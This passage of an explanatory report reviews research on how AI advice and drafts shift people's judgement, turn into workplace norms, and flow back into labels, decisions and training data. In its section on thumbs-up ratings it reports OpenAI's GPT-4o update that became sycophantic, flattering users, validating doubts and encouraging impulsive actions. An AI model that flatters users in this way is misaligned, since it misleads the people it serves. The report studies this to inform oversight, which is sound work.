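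Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments used the same task to test warnings, and the third shows roughly how much of the AI's effect persisted after it was turned off. People who had received no warning were wrong about 35% of the misleading samples while the AI was on and 24% once it was off. A group that never had an AI was wrong about 4% and 6% in the same two phases. The gap between the groups was therefore 31 percentage points with the AI on and 18 with it off, so a little over half of the effect persisted. The rest seems to have depended on the advice being present.

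The AI's bias also spread to cases it had never judged. Some of the later samples in that third experiment were exactly half dark and half light, so they had no right answer. People who had worked with the AI were more likely than the others to classify these samples in the direction of its bias. This may be the more relevant result for the complaints office, where cases without a clear answer leave the most room for judgement.

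### Whether warnings work

The table compares the messages in Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments by how often people were wrong about the samples that the AI also got wrong. (The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.)

| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
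| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups did better in every comparison, but not all of the differences were statistically significant. In the first experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off, and the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly at any stage. It is therefore plausible but unproven that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. The second experiment provides the strongest evidence, because people with the warning made significantly fewer errors over the whole task.

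In the third experiment, people with and without the warning did not differ significantly, whether the AI was on or off. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced carry-over, because in the final phase only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had an AI. This comparison is indirect, because one group can differ significantly from a control group while another falls just short, without the two differing reliably from each other. Together, the experiments suggest that a warning reduces carry-over somewhat in this task. It cannot be relied on to stop deference, since warned people in the third experiment still accepted about a third of the bad advice. The messages also did not significantly change how people classified the half-and-half samples in the first two experiments.

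The evidence on warnings is less encouraging for opinions. Digital Watch reports that telling participants about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The difference may be that someone who doubts the AI's diagnosis can look at the tissue sample again and see which colour is in the majority, while someone who doubts a suggested sentence about a societal issue has no similar way to check it. A caseworker can check a draft against the repair log, but the log doesn't show the correct payment for five weeks without hot water, so a warning would probably help her more with facts than with amounts.

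Warnings also have a drawback. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit bias warning made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

**Perceived authority.** Glickman and Sharot's participants switched more often when they thought an answer came from an AI. Beck and colleagues found that participants with more favourable views of AI and automation missed more of the AI's errors in the labelling task. They had surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week before the task, so the task cannot have caused those views, though some other trait might explain both the views and the missed errors.

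**Consistency.** In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, an algorithm that always erred in one direction biased people, while one with scattered errors did not. Vicente and Matute's simulated AI also erred consistently, and it made no errors in the first ten samples, which gave people time to start trusting it. Real systems can be far less regular, so their errors may carry over less into people's own judgement.

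**Time pressure.** Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more on AI suggestions when they had less time. In Beck and colleagues' own data, slower participants caught more errors once the analysis allowed for attitudes and demographics, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant four minutes, so their experiment can't show whether a longer deadline would have changed the results.

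**Lack of feedback.** Participants were not told whether an answer was right during the main part of these experiments, which probably made biased advice more influential. This is an inference, because none of the researchers varied the feedback. Feedback at the start was evidently not enough to prevent the effect, since Vicente and Matute's participants had practised on samples with corrections and had to pass a test before they used the AI.

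There is only weak evidence that seeing an AI system make mistakes reduces people's reliance on it. Beck and colleagues gave half their participants three correct suggestions first and the other half three wrong ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups treated the next seven. Other researchers, however, have found that a bad first impression reduces reliance. Noticing errors is not enough to stop people following them, because a person can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which recommendations are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's first 2026 experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that its error rate was 22%. This was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's guess, but they followed the AI's errors most.

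Expertise probably reduces AI's influence on a person's judgement, but it does not eliminate that influence. The survey of studies in the first section found weaker effects among experts doing familiar work. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, although they recruited from a general panel rather than from personnel departments. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues on responses to mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* concludes that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

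### Algorithm aversion and useful advice

People also reject AI advice that they ought to take. This is called algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithms' decisions and prefer those made by people. Beck and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake became more averse to it, even when it outperformed humans overall. A caseworker who gets one absurd AI draft might stop reading the others, and the model would then have little influence on her letters.

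Aversion and automation bias can occur in the same workforce, so an average can hide both. Beck and colleagues' sceptical participants were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. A model trained on their labels would learn from those wrong rejections too. Staff who distrust an optional tool can avoid its influence entirely by not using it, but a caseworker who must start from an AI draft will read it however little she trusts it.

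Some of the influence is beneficial. The accurate algorithm in Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment improved people's estimates. Vicente and Matute's third experiment (2026) seems to show another benefit. People who never had an AI did unexpectedly poorly on samples with 40% dark cells, misclassifying 13% of them in the final phase. People who had used the AI, which classified these samples correctly, misclassified 6% to 8% after it was turned off.

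This pattern fits a shift in where people drew the line between the two categories, so it shouldn't be read simply as learning. The AI put samples with 40% dark cells and samples with 60% dark cells in the same category, which was right for the first kind and wrong for the second. People improved on the first kind, got worse on the second, and leaned towards the AI's category on half-and-half samples, as they would if they had simply become readier to choose that category. Among people who weren't warned, the shift did more harm than good. Their errors on the 40% and 60% samples together averaged 15%, compared with just under 10% for people who never had the AI. A company that looked only at the cases where its tool was right would have seen an improvement.

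### How long anyone has measured

Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments in 2026 took about 14 and 13 minutes, so participants made their unaided judgements within minutes of the last recommendation. Only five of the 25 unaided samples were of the misleading kind, too few to show whether the effect was fading. In the research on writing assistants, participants took the survey after the writing task, and Technology Networks reported in 2023 that Jakesch's team was still looking into how long the change of opinion lasts.

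The longer observations come from medicine. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Researchers have also compared endoscopists' unaided examinations over months, but that work is about the loss of a skill, not the adoption of a system's answers.

A bias picked up in ten minutes may be gone by the next morning, particularly if the person returns to colleagues who judge differently. But the caseworker reads drafts every working day, so each day's exposure may renew whatever faded overnight, and her colleagues are reading drafts from the same model.

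## How AI output becomes a norm in an organisation

A caseworker whose judgement has shifted after months of reading AI drafts has acquired a habit. It becomes a norm in her office only when colleagues expect it of one another and correct anyone who departs from it. Many people can therefore share a habit without it being a norm. Once it is a norm, it can apply even to a new recruit who has never used the drafting tool. Liapis and Panagopoulos explain in detail how an organisation moves from shared habits to norms. Their argument is conceptual, and they cite other people's experiments but report none of their own.

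### Generation, selection, uptake and persistence

Suppose the housing company also buys a tool that turns a team leader's notes into a finished performance review. Liapis and Panagopoulos would divide the tool's influence into four parts.

Generation is the wording the tool offers. Its drafts might call employees "proactive" far more often than team leaders used to, and hardly ever mention patience with angry tenants. Selection is the standard team leaders use to decide whether a draft is acceptable. One might delete "proactive" because it is untrue of the employee, and another because it sounds like a job advertisement. Uptake is how often team leaders adopt the wording, including when one later types "proactive" into a review she writes without the tool. Persistence is whether the wording stays in use. A review may go into a personnel file that nobody opens again, or a team leader may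 copy half of it into next year's review.

The account is mainly about language and has to be extended somewhat to cover decisions. For example, a team leader could rewrite every sentence of an AI-drafted performance review but keep the tool's suggested rating of three out of five, which affects the employee's pay.

Liapis and Panagopoulos also insist on comparing any change with what would have happened without the tool. The word "proactive" may have been spreading through personnel departments for years, in which case the tool is only partly responsible for its spread. The opposite case is harder to detect. If the drafts match what team leaders would have written, the wording of reviews doesn't change even though the tool now produces much of it, and only provenance records would reveal this. A company that finds no change in its reviews can't conclude that the tool has no influence, since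 the drafts may be preserving a standard that team leaders would otherwise have revised.

### Templates and shared models

Some people's choices have much more influence than others' because they persist. Say the company's 40 team leaders write 400 reviews a year. If the tool's wording ends up in a tenth of them and nobody rereads those, it affects 40 reviews. If one personnel officer likes the wording and adds the heading "Is the employee proactive?" to the review form, it affects all 400 the following year, including those by team leaders who refuse to use the tool. Liapis and Panagopoulos similarly argue that an institution can make a small amount of uptake very consequential by writing a formulation into a rubric or style guide.

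Even without a template, low uptake can add up. In another invented example, team leaders take 90% of their descriptions of employees from the previous year's reviews and 10% from the tool. "Proactive" appeared in 20% of descriptions before the tool arrived, and it appears in 80% of the tool's. The share in the company's reviews rises to 26% after one year, 45% after five and 59% after ten. It never rises by more than six percentage points in a year, so nobody comparing this year's reviews with last year's is likely to be alarmed. (The calculation assumes that nobody pushes back and that the tool's drafts stay the same.)

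The team leaders also all use the same model. Before they had the tool, one might have favoured "dependable" and another "sharp", and across 40 people such quirks partly cancelled out. When everyone chooses from the same model's drafts, their choices lean the same way even though nobody agreed on it. Liapis and Panagopoulos expect this where people have similar standards and accept drafts without much scrutiny. The company may want less variation between team leaders, since two employees who do equal work should get similar reviews. However, errors that the team leaders share do not cancel out.

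The same reasoning applies across organisations, because many use the same few models. Liapis and Panagopoulos borrow from the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, who in 1983 described three ways organisations come to resemble one another: through rules imposed on them, imitation when they are unsure what to do, and shared professional training. A company unsure how to word its reviews might copy a competitor's template that came from the same model it uses. It would then take the agreement between the two companies as confirmation that the wording is right.

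Shared models also limit what people can choose. If the drafts never mention patience with angry tenants, a team leader who chooses carefully among them will still leave it out of a review unless she thinks of it herself.

### When a frequent phrase has become a norm

Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three markers of a norm. The first is correction. In this example, the personnel department would return a review because it lacks a comment on whether the employee is proactive. The second is expectation, when team leaders include the comment because they assume that everyone else does, and an employee whose review lacks it wonders what she did wrong. The third is codification, when the heading appears in the review form or in the training for new team leaders. All three can occur without anyone knowing that the wording came from a model.

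The markers separate a norm from a phrase that is merely common. "Proactive" could appear in nine out of ten reviews only because the tool inserts it and nobody removes it. If a team leader deletes it and neither the employee nor the personnel department notices, it is not a norm. Codification is probably the easiest marker to find, since an organisation can date the versions of its templates, but it is weak evidence alone because team leaders can respond to a template's heading with "see above" for years.

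Familiarity can help turn a common phrase into a norm. People judge new wording by what they are used to, so a review that would have seemed normal before the tool was introduced starts to look incomplete. The selection step, meant to keep out poor drafts, then depends partly on earlier drafts.

Liapis and Panagopoulos rank possible changes from shallow to deep and list the evidence for each. The performance review examples in the table are invented.

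| What changes | Example in performance reviews | Evidence, according to Liapis and Panagopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Words | More employees are "proactive" | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English |
| Set phrases and structure | Every review ends with a "growth area" | Emerging |
| Framing | Reviews treat an excessive caseload as a test of resilience | Experiments, limited to single sessions |
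| Concepts | "Good performance" comes to mean communicating early | None yet |
| Correction, expectation, codification | The personnel department returns reviews that don't conform | No systematic evidence |

The evidence is strongest for the changes that matter least, and no one has yet documented AI-drafted wording becoming a norm in an organisation.

### Value drift

In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd (2026), who teach at the University of Auckland Business School, use the term value drift for a slow change in what people at work regard as normal or acceptable as they adjust to whatever the technology makes easy. They argue that generative AI can change what counts as a good reason for a decision, because it writes the summaries, justifications and policy drafts in which an organisation explains itself.

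Bate and Lloyd give the example of a manager who uses AI to draft performance feedback because she wants to avoid a hard conversation. The tone becomes smoother, but it is harder to find her judgement in the text or to hold her accountable for it. In another example, a sole trader answers customers with instant AI replies, until good service comes to mean a fast answer more than a considered one. Nobody breaks a rule in either case, and the change happens because the tool is helpful. Bate and Lloyd compare this to social media, which in their view changed what people mean by privacy, though people still value it.

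This is an opinion article with no data, and its examples are hypothetical. The argument is plausible and fits the account by Liapis and Panagopoulos, but like theirs, it lacks evidence that wording changes values. Researchers could test the feedback example fairly easily by giving people reviews from before and after the tool was introduced, with the ratings removed, and asking them to guess each rating. If AI drafting hides the manager's judgement, guesses about the later reviews should be less accurate. Bate and Lloyd also treat smoothness as a loss, but some managers write blunt, badly explained feedback, and their staff might understand a smoother version better.

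### A support assistant trained on the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides much firmer evidence about uptake, persistence and convergence in a real organisation. The study uses data from 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software firm. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States.

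The firm gave some of its agents an assistant that suggested replies during a chat and linked to relevant technical documents. Its developer had fine-tuned a GPT language model on past conversations, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also marked the conversations of agents the firm considered top performers, so that the model would learn from them in particular. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore.

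Agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because training sessions and licences were limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in an agent's results after she got the assistant with the results of agents who didn't have it yet. Managers decided who went first, so the order was not random, but the researchers found similar gains among 22 agents who got the assistant in an earlier randomised pilot.

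With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. New agents benefited most, and those with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

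Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a model that compares the meaning of texts to score the similarity of two sets of chats from 0 to 1. Among agents without the AI assistant, the similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled agents' chats stayed at about 0.55. Among those with it, the score rose to 0.61. Even an individual agent's chats from different months scored only about 0.67 against one another, so the rise is larger than it looks. Low-skilled agents' language changed more than that of top performers, which fits the idea that they moved towards the better agents. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since customers' questions may also have changed.

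Agents' English also came closer to American usage, especially in the Philippines. The change was partly in clarity and partly in convention. The researchers' fluency score measured how much an agent sounded like a native speaker of American English. They note that Filipino agents often wished customers "a blessed day", which is correct English but an uncommon greeting in the United States.

The assistant occasionally failed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers test whether agents still worked faster without its suggestions. Agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement occurred among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, not among those who had often ignored them.

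This finding extends the evidence on carry-over from minutes to months, and the effect was useful in this case. The estimates are noisy, though, because outages were rare. Outages also did not occur at random, and the researchers knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them may have been quicker learners anyway.

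On average, agents followed 38% of the AI's suggestions. The rate rose over time, and it rose as fast among the most skilled agents as among the rest, even though the most skilled agents' work had become slightly worse by some measures. The firm's bonuses may have encouraged agents to follow more suggestions, since they usually depended on chats per hour as well as the share of problems solved.

The developer continued to train the model on top agents' conversations. If those agents increasingly send the model's own suggestions, their chats contain fewer new solutions for the next version to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions may then be less effective at solving new problems, and they ask whether firms should pay workers for the data they provide. A top agent currently has little reason to spend ten minutes working out a better answer that will mostly benefit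 other people.

The researchers found no sign of decline during the study. Agents who joined later, and so started with a more recently updated model, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones had. This is reassuring about short-term productivity, but it doesn't show whether the updated model's suggestions had become less varied, because a model could offer a narrower range of replies and still help a beginner just as much.

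Letting people know that their work will help train an AI system may encourage original contributions. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis in which people played a bargaining game. Those who thought their choices would help train an AI system were more likely to reject unfair offers, even at a cost to themselves, because they wanted to teach it what was fair. Top support agents who know that their chats train the assistant might likewise take more care over them, although a game about fairness is very different from support work.

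*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field study of customer service at Alibaba, describes the findings of Brynjolfsson and colleagues as consistent with effective practices spreading from capable workers to others. This does not show that the assistant created a norm, because practices can spread without anyone expecting others to follow them or correcting those who do not. The agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked individually and had weekly feedback sessions with their managers. If managers had begun to criticise agents for departing from the suggested style, that would have been correction, but the researchers did not report whether this happened.

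Unlike many organisations, the firm also knew whether its customers' problems were solved, so it could train the model on good outcomes and check whether the agents' new habits worked. Performance reviews have no comparable outcome to check against, so a tool trained on past reviews would learn what managers wrote, whether or not they had judged their staff correctly.

### Changed vocabulary in institutions and speech

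Beyond individual firms, researchers have mostly studied the wording of texts. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates by Liang and colleagues (2025) that in late 2024 language models helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. Liang and colleagues also found AI-assisted text in consumer complaints to a US federal agency and in job postings, more often in those from small and young firms. So a complaints office may well receive AI-assisted letters as well as send them. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that this assistance can help people who aren't fluent in official language, but that it makes their complaints sound like everyone else's.

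These figures estimate the share of text that a model helped to produce. They don't show whether an official drafted the statement and had a model tidy the English, or accepted one the model had written, including its arguments and emphasis.

The effect also reaches speech, where people have no draft in front of them. Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to Communications of the ACM, they found that speakers had begun to use words that AI systems overuse, such as "delve", "realm" and "meticulous", even on religious podcasts. Liapis and Panagopoulos report that the same researchers found that brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them. This helps to rule out other reasons for the words becoming fashionable.

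Changed vocabulary is good evidence that people pick up language from AI and keep using it, but poor evidence that their standards have changed. A team leader can start calling careful employees "meticulous" and still rate them exactly as before, or start marking down quiet employees without using any new words. To detect a changed standard, a researcher would need to compare how she rates the same work before and after.

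Words typical of AI output can become less common even when AI's influence isn't shrinking. "Delve" became markedly less common in scientific abstracts on a large preprint site after the public learned that it was typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta, whose study Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, interpret the decline as authors changing how they select and edit the model's output. Anyone tracking only that word would have concluded that AI's influence was shrinking, although authors were still using the model.

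### What helps or hinders correction

A new norm spreads more slowly if people question it, and one of the simplest ways to question a draft is to show it to a colleague. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested whether using AI makes people less inclined to do this. In each of ten scenarios, 248 American knowledge workers imagined completing work tasks with or without AI and said how much they would want a particular colleague's feedback.

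Participants were less inclined to seek help after using AI, by an average of 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and also significant for getting feedback on a piece of work (0.26), but smaller and not statistically significant for looking up information or seeking reassurance. Whether the AI had assisted with the task or done all of it made no detectable difference. Participants were about 0.3 points more inclined to ask for help when colleagues could see the AI conversation in a shared workspace than when the conversation was private. Some explained that they wouldn't have to describe the problem from scratch, or that colleagues could see they had already tried.

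These are modest differences in what people said they would do in imaginary situations. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI regularly and did not distrust it. If the result holds in real offices, AI would weaken correction during brainstorming and feedback, where it is most needed because a colleague might suggest something missing from the model's output. But a colleague who reads drafts from the same model all day may approve the same wording, so asking for help provides less of a check as more of the office uses the tool. Shared workspaces could have mixed effects, because colleagues who can see an AI draft can copy it as well as criticise it.

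Correction is also harder when people hide their use of AI. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 knowledge workers and found that they could regard removing the signs of AI use as proof of their own expertise. This reduced their chances to learn from one another and made their work less transparent. Colleagues then read AI wording as the considered view of an experienced person. Knowing the source would not protect them completely, since people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment picked up more bias from a network when they knew it was an AI. But hiding the source stops anyone from noticing that ten colleagues who seem to agree all used the same tool.

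The people who receive AI output can object to it too. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine getting a performance review from their supervisor. Everyone read the same review, but the researchers varied what they said about who had written it. The table shows average answers on seven-point scales, where a higher score is more favourable.

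| How the supervisor produced the feedback | Would correct the mistake | Would take questions to the supervisor | Effect on the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it alone | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Reviewed and approved an AI text | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Sent an AI text unchanged | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The employees reacted much worse to feedback that came entirely from AI than to feedback from the supervisor alone. Their reactions to feedback that the supervisor wrote and then refined with AI did not differ significantly from their reactions to the supervisor's unaided feedback. Marót and colleagues warn that the prominent labels may have exaggerated the differences. Only 64% of participants correctly recalled how the supervisor had produced the feedback.

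This dislike could slow the spread of an AI-drafted standard, because employees who don't accept a review are less likely to change their behaviour to suit it. But it may not lead to correction. Participants who read AI feedback were also the least willing to take questions to their supervisor, so a team leader whose AI-drafted reviews miss the point might hear fewer complaints about them. Employees can react to AI authorship only if someone tells them or they guess, and Xia and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of employees did not disclose their use of generative AI to their employer.

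Old habits can also outlast a system's influence, even when the law requires people to consider its output. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a statistical risk score when deciding on bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the change eroded as they returned to their previous habits. Many of those judges had presumably formed their habits before the score became compulsory. A team leader who has only ever written reviews from AI drafts has no earlier habits to return to, and the company will employ more people like her as its older staff leave.

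## How influenced judgements enter records and training data

An office's templates and new recruits can pass on a standard that came from AI drafts. The standard affects another AI output only if someone records it and a system later uses the record. This could happen in four ways at the housing company.

| Route | What the company keeps | What it can lose | Who or what uses it next |
|---|---|---|---|
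| Corrected labels | The final label | What the person would have chosen without a suggestion | Developers who train or test a model on the labels |
| Decisions and outcomes | The decision, and its result if there is one | What would have happened after the opposite decision | Developers of the next decision tool |
| Accepted drafts and ratings | The letter, or a thumbs-up | Whether the person agreed or was in a hurry | The vendor, or the company's own developers |
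| Saved summaries | The summary, and notes that colleagues based on it | Which notes rest on the same summary | The company's assistant, with no retraining |

### Labels that begin as suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much suggestions change labels by comparing people who saw suggestions with people who did not. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues lacked this comparison. Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 people online to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations with themes. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from New York discussions about Covid-19 and vaccines, with 20 possible labels. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some people saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by OpenAI's GPT-4, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the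 form.

When people worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the labels it had proposed. When people could see the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were presented. The effect was about as strong when the researchers disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. Highlighting the suggested labels in the form had a particularly strong effect on unanimity, raising the share chosen by all five people from 8% to 38%.

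Schroeder and colleagues then tested GPT-4 against the people's labels, as a developer might. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses correct ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had read its suggestions, although its answers were the same both times. The score of a Llama model from Meta rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

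The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. Twenty labels are a lot to keep in mind, and a suggestion may remind people of one they would have overlooked. The task was also subjective, and people working alone often disagreed. But the score would have risen whether the suggestions improved the labels or made them worse, so it can't be used to judge how good GPT-4 is.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. A health department that counted the assisted labels might decide to publish more statistics, even though the higher count came from the labelling method.

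The usual quality checks may miss this. Developers often take agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, but Beck and colleagues point out that it can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion. Paying for accuracy may not help either. They promised half their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. (The bonus was small, and the task may simply have been hard.)

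The people in these two experiments were crowd workers, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might resist the suggestions better.

### Crowd workers who use a chatbot

A developer who wants labels free of AI influence can hire people and show them no suggestions, but the workers may consult a chatbot anyway. According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), some participants in online studies have a model translate the instructions or improve their English, some use one to get through tedious questions, and in extreme cases participants hand the entire study to an AI agent that operates the browser.

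*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* uses keystroke data to estimate how often crowd workers answer with a chatbot's help. The study covered 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025 and flagged those who pasted text or typed far fewer characters than their answers contained. After checking each flagged case by hand, the researchers concluded that about 9% of participants had submitted answers consistent with help from AI or another person, even though the study had included steps to deter this. The method would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer, so the true share could be higher. Estimates for other platforms and for longer writing tasks are much higher, and no single rate applies to crowd work in general.

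The flagged participants also outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A developer who buys labels and keeps the workers with the best answers may therefore be selecting those who use a chatbot. The resulting dataset, paid for as human work, would contain a higher proportion of AI output than the answers from the full pool of workers.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some organisations can train on what happened after a decision instead of on someone's opinion. A lender, for example, can record whether a borrower repaid. A borrower's default doesn't depend on what the loan officer thought of the model's advice, but the lender observes repayment only for people who got a loan. Earlier decisions therefore determine which cases have a known outcome, which is called the problem of selective labels.

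In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for loans and the lender approves 600, of whom 540 repay. The lender knows that 90% of those it approved repaid, but not how many of the other 400 would have. If it trains its next model only on borrowers, the model learns nothing directly about applicants like those the lender refused. The lender could include them by counting every refusal as a default, but the model would then learn to copy the old refusals.

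Because outcomes are missing for refused applicants, the lender's records can correct a model that is too optimistic about applicants but not one that is too pessimistic. Suppose 100 of the applicants are self-employed and 85 of them would repay, but the model estimates their chance of repaying at 60% and recommends refusing them all. If the loan officers agree, the lender gets no repayment data that could correct the estimate, and next year's model may repeat it. If the model had instead overrated these applicants, the lender would have made bad loans and soon noticed.

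Disagreement between people used to fill some of the gaps in an organisation's records. If one loan officer distrusted self-employed applicants but a colleague lent to them, the lender still learned something about how they repaid. If both officers now follow the same model, the lender loses this unplanned variation in decisions. Their deference therefore affects both the decisions it records and the outcomes it can observe.

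The lender could recover some of the missing information by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random. If it lent to 50 of the 400 and 35 repaid, it would estimate a repayment rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but it would lose money on the 15 defaults. Relying on loan officers who occasionally overrule the model would be cheaper but less informative, because they presumably pick the refused applicants who look most promising.

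The complaints office gets a weaker form of the same information when a tenant appeals against a refusal, which gives the company a second opinion. But if tenants give up or don't know they can appeal, their files look just like those of correctly refused complaints.

### Accepted drafts and thumbs-up ratings

People can also train a model by reacting to its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this seems to have gone wrong. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made its answers more sycophantic, meaning that they were aimed too much at pleasing users. The answers flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

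Among other changes, the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal, or training score, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

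Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were not an independent check, because training on the same kind of judgement had already taught the model to please people.

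OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. User feedback had contributed to the problem, and was also among the evidence that alerted OpenAI to it.

The case is good evidence that user ratings enter training, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed to this failure, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings. The episode also does not show that ChatGPT had changed its users' judgement beforehand, since people may always have liked to hear that they were right.

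An organisation can infer ratings from what staff do with drafts, even if it never asks for ratings. Suppose caseworkers at the housing company send 60 of every 100 drafts unchanged. They agree with 45 of these and send the other 15 because a rewrite isn't worth the trouble. A developer who treats every unchanged letter as an endorsement would count 60 endorsements, although caseworkers agreed with only 45. Edited letters are more informative because a developer can compare them with the original drafts, but the edits won't show objections that a caseworker had no time to act on.

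### When people know they are training a model

Besides being influenced by AI output they have read, people may behave differently because they know that an AI system will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on this, using the ultimatum game mentioned in the previous section. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other accepts, both are paid accordingly. If the other refuses, neither gets anything.

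The design is clearest in the first experiment of an earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023). Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI refused more of the offers of $3 or less, while the two groups treated higher offers alike. Turning down $3 could cost a participant at most 15 cents, because the bonus was only 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round.

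In a second experiment, people behaved the same way even though only others would meet the AI they trained, which suggests that participants in the first were not simply protecting their own earnings in the later session. The 2024 paper also reports that participants who had trained an AI kept refusing more often when they played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything.

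The researchers did not ask people why they changed their behaviour. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about what the AI would learn. The change is still a problem for developers, who would normally assume that people make the same choices during training as they would otherwise.

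If the housing company tells caseworkers that their letters will train the next model, they may write the letters they would like it to imitate. Those letters could be a better guide to a fair payment than letters written in a rush, but a worse guide to how the office usually decides, so whether the data is worse depends on what the developer wants. Treiman also warns that other people might have different agendas. A caseworker who thinks the model will replace her, for example, has little reason to write her best letters.

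### Summaries that return without retraining

Labels, decisions and ratings used as training data affect a model only when a developer retrains it, which takes time and money. But AI output saved in a company's document store can affect new answers the same day. Many workplace assistants search such a store before they answer (the retrieval-augmented generation mentioned in the first section), so an assistant may base an answer on its own earlier summaries.

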